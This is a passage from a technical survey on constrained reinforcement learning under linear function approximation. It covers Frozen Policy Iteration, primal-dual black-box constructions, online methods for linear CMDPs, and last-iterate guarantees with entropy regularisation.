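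After each episode, the learner finds the last step at which it took an uncovered action, records the total reward from that step onwards, and discards everything before it. Suppose an episode contains uncovered actions at steps 3 and 6. After step 6, the learner makes only greedy choices in covered states. The return from step 3 includes the exploratory choice at step 6, which a later policy need not repeat, so it would be a misleading estimate of that policy's value.

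The learner then freezes its policy at covered states. Because transitions are deterministic, the recorded action always leads to the same sequence of covered states, so the recorded return stays valid for all later policies without new rollouts. With random transitions, the same action might lead to an uncovered state next time, and the learner cannot tell from one episode how likely that is. CAPI-QPI-Plan solves this by restarting many times from the same state-action pair.

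Over T episodes, the total loss is at most of order dH³√T, up to logarithmic factors. For H = 1, this matches the best possible rate for linear bandits. With d = 16 and H = 10, the bound on the average loss per episode falls to 1 after 256 million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

Ke and colleagues note that many standard benchmarks have deterministic transitions, including Cartpole, Acrobot and the robots of the MuJoCo physics simulator, where randomness enters mainly through the starting position. They also ran a proof-of-concept version on standard control tasks. But deterministic transitions make the realizability assumption much harder to satisfy. Each state-action pair then leads to only one next state, so P(s′|s,a) is always 0 or 1. Viewed as functions of (s,a), one for each reachable next state s′, these probabilities are linearly independent. If the assumption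 holds with ω = 0 and d features, then at any step after the first, at most d reachable states can have actions that differ in value.

A small error ω does not relax this limit by much. Suppose that N states at the same step each have two actions whose values differ by at least Δ under some policy. Choose one pair that leads to each state, and use the linear fits to predict whether each chosen pair leads to each state. This gives an N × N table of rank at most d, and every entry is within e = 2ω/Δ of the identity matrix. The squared trace of a matrix is at most its rank times the sum of its squared entries, so

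d ≥ N(1−e)²/((1+e)² + (N−1)e²).

For ω = 0.01, Δ = 1 and d = 16, N can be at most 17. If Δ is 0.1 instead, the inequality no longer limits N.

Frozen Policy Iteration applies to problems with any number of starting states, provided that only a few later choices matter much or that those that do have a special structure. Smoothness does not help here, because the argument that all policies have smooth values requires noise in the transitions.

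### Adding a constraint

A constraint can make many more states matter. Suppose 1,000 positions along a ledge are reachable at the same step of a deterministic problem. At each position, one action steps off the ledge, which loses one point of constraint signal but no reward. For ω = 0.01, the inequality above then requires at least 667 features, whereas the ledge would require none if only the reward had to be linear.

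An algorithm that ignores states where the actions have equal value must therefore check both the reward and the constraint values. On the ledge, the reward alone does not distinguish the actions. The combined value r + λc can also be equal for actions with different constraint values, as in the one-state example at λ = 1. Following a fixed policy there does not reduce the Lagrangian, but the constraint total can be anywhere from 0 to 10, depending on the policy.

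The constraint also helps in one respect, because the calculation with two policies works for either signal. If the actions at s′ differ in reward or constraint value, then P(s′|s,a) is linear in φ. The probability of reaching a state that a constrained learner cannot ignore is therefore still linear in φ.

Frozen Policy Iteration does not extend directly to primal-dual updates because it permanently freezes the policy at each covered state, while a primal-dual method has to change that policy whenever λ changes. Importance weights could let the learner reuse old returns for a few policy changes, as in Confident-NPG-CMDP, but after that it needs new returns from the same core pairs and may have no way to get back to them.

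One way around this is to treat the unconstrained algorithm as a black box. In each round, the learner fixes λ and runs the algorithm from scratch with reward r + λc, whose action-value functions are linear for all policies when those of r and c are. It then follows the resulting policy for some more episodes, averages their constraint totals and updates λ. Each round's policy is nearly optimal for its λ, so the usual regret argument applies and the mixture of these policies achieves relaxed feasibility. The constraint estimate requires no features, because it is an average over real episodes from their start.

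When action values are exactly linear and transitions are deterministic, this construction with Frozen Policy Iteration takes polynomially many episodes and polynomial time. The multiplier needs about (UH/ε)² rounds, and each round needs about d²H⁶(1+U)²/ε² episodes because the combined reward is up to 1 + U times as large. With d = 16, H = 10, U = 10 and ε = 1, the total is about 3 × 10¹⁴ episodes, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. With the 2023 algorithm of Weisz and colleagues in place of Frozen Policy Iteration, the construction also handles random transitions in polynomially many episodes, but its running time is not polynomial.

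Its main weakness is that it can violate safety constraints during learning. Every run starts exploring from scratch, and Frozen Policy Iteration takes an uncovered action wherever it finds one, even at a ledge. These violations are harmless in a simulator but can do damage on a real machine, and a guarantee for the final mixture does not limit them.

### Learning online with linear transitions

The linear CMDP assumption removes the need to return to old states. When transition probabilities are linear in φ, so is the expected value of any function of the next state. The learner can therefore take every transition it has observed, label each with its current estimate of the next state's value, and fit a linear function to these labels. Old transitions are as useful as recent ones for evaluating the current policy, since a transition does not depend on how the episode continued. This regression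 can fail under q^π-realizability alone, as the three-state example showed.

The learner adds to each estimate a bonus proportional to the norm from the cover test. The bonus is largest for actions with little data, so the learner tries them during ordinary episodes. This approach, called optimism in the face of uncertainty, needs no restarts and is computationally efficient when transitions are linear.

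Tian and colleagues report two results for constrained online learning under this assumption, from *Provably Efficient Safe Exploration via Primal-Dual Policy Optimization* (Ding, Wei and colleagues, 2021) and *Towards Achieving Sub-Linear Regret and Hard Constraint Violation in Model-Free RL* (Ghosh, Zhou and Shroff, 2024). In both, the total loss of reward and the total constraint violation over T episodes grow like √T times a polynomial in d and H. The averages per episode therefore go to zero, even counting the episodes spent on exploration.

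The total violation depends on whether safe episodes can offset unsafe ones. Suppose a learner in the one-state example alternates between the always-risky and always-safe policies for 100 episodes. The shortfalls of 5 and the surpluses of 5 cancel, so the net violation is zero. The hard violation counts only the shortfalls and comes to 250. The net violation may be the right measure for a power budget, but not when violations cause injuries, because a safe episode does not make up for an earlier injury.

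*A Simple Reward-Free Approach to Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Miryoosefi and Jin, 2022) gives an algorithm that needs about d³H⁶/ε² samples to find a nearly optimal policy. With d = 16, H = 10 and ε = 1, this is about 4 billion samples, roughly 75,000 times fewer than the black-box construction needs. Constants and logarithmic factors could change that ratio considerably, but the advantage grows as ε shrinks because the sample count scales as 1/ε² instead of 1/ε⁴.

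### Guarantees for the last policy

Most of these methods return a mixture, because the policy and the multiplier keep circling around their best values. Tran, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs*, object that people deploy a single policy, and that good averages say little about the last one. To stop the circling, their method adds two terms to the Lagrangian:

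L_τ(π, λ) = V_r^π + λ(V_c^π − b) + τ·(expected total entropy of π) + (τ/2)λ².

The entropy term rewards random action choices, and the last term penalizes large multipliers. The policy update is still a softmax step, but with −τ·log π(a|s) added to the reward. The multiplier is scaled by 1 − ητ before each correction, where η is the step size.

In the one-state example with τ = 0.1 and η = 0.04, a small deviation from p = 1/2 and λ = 1 doubles about every 350 rounds without the extra terms, because each update overshoots slightly. With them, the deviation halves about every 350 rounds and the last policy converges, but to a slightly different point, with p = 0.51, λ = 0.996 and a constraint total of 4.90 instead of 5. This shortfall equals τλ. A smaller τ reduces the bias but slows convergence, since the step size has to shrink along with τ.

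Because of this compromise, guarantees for the last policy require many episodes. For problems small enough to tabulate, an earlier analysis by Müller and colleagues (2024) needed on the order of 1/ε¹⁴ episodes, which Tran and colleagues reduce to 1/ε⁶. Halving ε then takes 64 times as many episodes instead of about 16,000, whereas a mixture needs only four times as many. Tran and colleagues extend their framework to linear CMDPs and to more general function classes. They believe their last-iterate guarantees are the first for such problems to hold after a finite number of episodes and also deal with exploration. In their experiment on a synthetic linear CMDP, the regularised method was stable, while the version without the extra terms oscillated more.

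The framework separates the error of the critic, which estimates values, from the error of the actor, which stores the policy. The critic's estimates must be optimistic and close to the true values, while the actor must be compact. The exact softmax policy depends on the sum of all past estimates. Because of the optimism bonuses, this sum is generally not linear in the features, so storing it would take more and more memory. Tran and colleagues instead fit a fixed number of parameters after each round. The actor error ε_act measures how much progress towards the regularised solution this fit loses, and it adds ηHε_act to the bound in every round.

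The fit only has to reproduce differences between actions, because subtracting the same number from the value of every action in a state does not change the softmax. Tran and colleagues therefore allow the fit to subtract any state-dependent baseline b(s). In the one-state example, the single feature that marks the risky action missed the reward values by 4.5, but it fits them exactly with a baseline of 4.5.

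Fitting differences does not avoid the factor √d, where d is now the number of actor features. The actor trains on a core set of triplets, each with one state and two actions, and checks the fit only on that set. The best core set has about d triplets, up to logarithmic factors, and extrapolating from it to all other triplets can multiply the fitting error by about √d.

The baseline also does not help the critic, since the multiplier update needs the constraint total itself. q^π-realizability does not guarantee that a linear critic exists for the regularised problem either, because the entropy values must be linear as well as the reward and constraint values. In the three-state example, suppose that s₂ has two actions with the same reward, constraint signal and features, while s₃ still has one. The reward values remain exactly linear. But under a uniform policy the entropy is log 2 at s₂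 and zero at s₃, so with γ = 0.9 the entropy values of a₁ and a₂ differ by 0.62, although the two state-action pairs have the same features. The best linear fit therefore has an error of 0.31τ. With linear transitions this error disappears, because the expected value of any function of the next state, including the entropy there, is linear in φ.
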